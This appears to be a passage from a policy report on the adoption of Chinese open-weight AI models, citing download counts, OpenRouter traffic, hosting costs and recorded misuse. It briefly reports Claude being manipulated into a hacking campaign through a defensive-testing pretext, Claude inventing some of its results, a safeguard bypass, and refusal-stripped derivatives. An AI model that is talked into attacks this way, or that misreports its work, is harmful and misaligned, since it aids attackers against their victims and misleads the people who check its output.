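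*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a narrower count that leaves out search tools and image generators. It tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and found that Chinese models passed American ones in downloads in late July 2025. From November 2023 to March 2026, Chinese models were downloaded 1.15 billion times, or 56 per cent of the total, and American models 723 million times.

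### Small models and old models

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Across all of Hugging Face, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many.

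Moonshot's models are among the strongest published, but they had only roughly 37 million downloads in 2026. Qwen had about 55 times as many. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* compares the adoption of models from Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax to a rounding error.

DeepSeek accounts for 47 per cent of tracked downloads of models with more than 250 billion parameters. The most downloaded model of that size in May 2026 was its R1, with 24.8 million downloads. R1 was then 16 months old, so the most widely copied very large model was more than a year behind the frontier. Download counts also don't measure how many people run these models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, had 11.7 million downloads, but certainly fewer people than that have the hardware to run it.

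American companies do better with mid-sized models. To compare models of different sizes and ages fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 on this measure six months after its release, and Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6 after three months. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. At 4 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b takes about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, which probably helps explain its popularity.

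### Models that other people build on Qwen

Adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it, so the number of derivatives is a better sign than downloads that developers value a model. Lambert and Brand found that 70 per cent of the new derivatives published in February 2026 started from a Chinese model, compared with 10 per cent in November 2023. Nearly all of the derivatives of Chinese models were based on Qwen. Their count excludes copies that were only converted to another file format.

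The number of Qwen derivatives depends on what counts as a derivative. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report, which lists 151,448 models based on Qwen, 2.6 times as many as on Meta's models. Alibaba puts the figure at over 300,000. Most derivatives probably have few users, since at least half of all models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads. The number of derivatives is therefore a better measure of Qwen's standing among developers than of how many people use it.

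### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models and publishes how many tokens each one handles, so its figures reflect use rather than copying. In a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chinese open models' share of tokens rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at times in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) reported. Wallstreetcn reported that American companies sent about 58 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in July.

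The weekly totals for each country are incomplete. For one week in September, Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 61.2 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 21.8 trillion for American ones, out of 127 trillion. The remaining 44 trillion is far too many for models from other countries, so the country figures probably cover only the most popular models. The Chinese total may also include models with closed weights.

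A bigger problem is that OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because it covers a limited selection of users and models and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. A company that only wants Claude or ChatGPT can buy it directly from the developer. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 300 trillion a week, which is more than OpenRouter handled across all its models a year later. OpenRouter's data also excludes everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

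Shares can also change quickly, because customers can switch models with little effort. By January, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27 per cent of the tokens that went to leading open models. Token counts also don't show how many people use a model. One programming agent running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking for recipes, and developers have good reason to give such jobs to the cheapest model that can do them.

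| What the figure counts | Period | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of models under a year old, without repeats | Year to August 2025 | 17.1% | Longpre and colleagues |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year to spring 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives of those language models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
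| OpenRouter tokens, leading open models only | January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenRouter tokens, American companies | July 2026 | 58% | Wallstreetcn |
| OpenRouter tokens, all customers | Week to 22 November 2026 | 53% | Yicai Global |

By nearly all of these measures, China leads every other country in open models. None of them shows China's share of all AI use, which must be much smaller than its share on OpenRouter because the most popular American services hardly appear there.

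### Use by country

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It put use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft sells competing services, but the pattern is believable because American companies do not offer their chatbots in several of these countries and DeepSeek's app is free. The public weights probably make no difference to most of these users, because they are using DeepSeek's own service.

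Open weights matter more to governments and companies that want to adapt a model. In November 2025 AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, released a model for Southeast Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The programme had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Rai reports that Alibaba also sells Qwen to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud service. A model with 32 billion parameters is useful for translation or customer service, and a government agency can run it on a single GPU. Qwen's adoption in Singapore is evidence of Chinese influence on the software other countries use, which is a separate issue from the spread of dangerous capabilities.

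### Who can run the largest models

At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. That is too little for K3, even before counting the memory needed to process text, so K3 needs two such servers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, at 1.2 terabytes, is also slightly too large for one server, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at 0.8 terabytes, fits.

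Newer chips make this easier. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight of them can hold K3. At the November rental price of $7.19 per chip-hour, that server would cost about $58 an hour, or $41,000 for 30 days. It would be slow and could serve only a few people at once. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $330,000 for the same period.

A small group can run K3 privately if it has a few tens of thousands of dollars and somebody who knows how to set up a cluster. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a successful ransomware gang easily could. The company that rents out the servers knows who is paying and could check the customer's identity, but it normally can't see what the customer asks the model. American controls on chip sales to China don't stop a group elsewhere from renting a server.

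Most people who want to use K3 will pay a commercial host by the token, so they won't need special hardware. A host can keep records, filter requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. But hosts have different standards, and a user banned by one can try another. Some may keep no records, which would appeal to customers with legitimate secrets as well as to criminals.

Small models can run without a hosting company or a cluster of servers. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Willison, 2026) describes running a compressed, 72.5-gigabyte version of an Alibaba model with 125 billion parameters on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine that cost about $4,000 at launch. Compression at this level usually makes a model somewhat worse. Models with a few billion parameters run on an ordinary laptop, and anyone can use one of the many derivatives whose makers have removed the refusals. Nobody can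 monitor this use, though models small enough to run this way are also much less capable than larger ones.

Under the non-proliferation rationale, the group with rented servers is the most worrying, because it can combine a nearly current model with complete privacy. This group is also the hardest to detect in adoption figures, because its single download would be one among billions and its requests would never pass through OpenRouter.

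### The American limits on Mythos and Fable

For weeks in June 2026, foreigners could not use Anthropic's best models, which provides a rough test of whether limits on closed models make people turn to open ones. The restriction came from a Commerce Department letter dated 12 June, which covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. They cite reports that officials acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their full hacking abilities.

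The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, which was otherwise open only to approved American institutions. Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. No similar order appears to have followed by early December, but the government still has other means of control. An executive order in June set up a process for officials to review frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly given the government a say in who can buy their most advanced systems.

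The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The available figures show no clear jump in the use of Chinese open models in June, as there should have been if many customers had reached the same conclusion and acted on it at once. Chinese models began their unbroken lead on OpenRouter in the week that ended on 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. American companies had been moving towards Chinese models since January, and by March were already sending them more tokens than they sent to American models. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a steady 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of the year.

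One figure does fit the idea. Chinese models' share among American companies, which had also lost access to Anthropic's models, reached 63 per cent in the first week of July before falling back to 58. But a one-week peak could easily be chance, and this one came as Fable was returning.

Price better explains the longer trend. In August, DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Pro on the same day SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) places both models in the top tier and puts DeepSeek's price at less than a seventh of Grok's.

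The order may still have a larger effect, because governments take longer to react than software developers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to smaller countries as a hedge, but warn that China could restrict its future models too. A country that has already downloaded K3 would keep it, but the model would fall further behind the most advanced models every month.

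### Recorded misuse

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that since September it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

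The NCSC's finding is the best official evidence that open models contribute to crime. The timing is also suggestive, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released the weights of strong new models in late July or August. But resold access usually means access to a closed model, and American companies released stronger models in the same months. There appears to be no public breakdown of how many attackers used open models and how many used closed ones. The "cheap open models" may also not be Chinese, since OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia publish weights too.

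In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported the clearest recorded case of misuse involving a named Chinese open-weight model. Someone had sent Ukrainian officials malicious software that, once on a victim's computer, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for gathering information and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence.

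The model was eight months old, had 32 billion parameters and was far behind the frontier. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. The attackers also used a copy hosted by Hugging Face instead of running their own, so the host could have cut off their access. This case proves that a state's hackers have used a Chinese open model in a real operation, but it is poor evidence that the model let them do anything they couldn't have done without it.

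A far more ambitious campaign used Claude, a closed American model. Anthropic detected it in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state group, which had got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as defensive security tests. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also invented some of its results, so people had to check its work.

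Chinese state hackers could have run DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi K2 for free on their own servers, where Anthropic could not have detected them. They apparently chose an American service because it was better at the job. As open models improve, the advantage of a closed model may become too small to justify the risk of detection.

The New York Times reported that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI models, most of them closed, to plan attacks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

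### Why the added harm is so hard to estimate

Misuse of open models is probably under-reported compared with misuse of closed models, though nobody knows by how much. These cases therefore don't show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic knew about the 2025 campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its service. If the same group had run Kimi K2 on rented servers, no AI company would have seen the requests, and investigators would have had to work out from the victims' computers that a model was involved, and which one. CERT-UA could name Qwen only because the malicious software contacted a public host.

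Even a count of attacks would not establish how many the models made possible, because some attackers would have succeeded without them. Suppose investigators found that 40 out of 100 successful AI-assisted attacks had used a Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese models added all 40 if none of the attackers had an alternative, but only 10 if 30 of them would have done just as well with resold access to Claude, an American open model or ordinary hacking tools. To estimate the real number, researchers would need to know what the attackers tried first, how much time and money they spent and how often they failed. Security agencies may have some of this information, but they have not published it.

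The misuse of open-weight models should be weighed against their benefits to defenders. A hospital in a country without access to the best American models can use open weights to look for flaws in its own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski worry most about such organisations, which face better-equipped attackers but often lack the staff to use AI in their defence. They note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. That suggests the extra harm has come mainly from more attempts, not new abilities, and a cheap model can increase the number of attempts even if it is months behind the best ones.

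Records of misuse are least informative about the rarest dangers, such as biological weapons. There appears to be no public case of an open-weight model helping someone make one. That is only slightly reassuring about the models released so far, because very few people try and the strongest open models have been available for less than six months. If a published model did give real help, the first evidence might be an attack, and by then the weights would be on thousands of computers.
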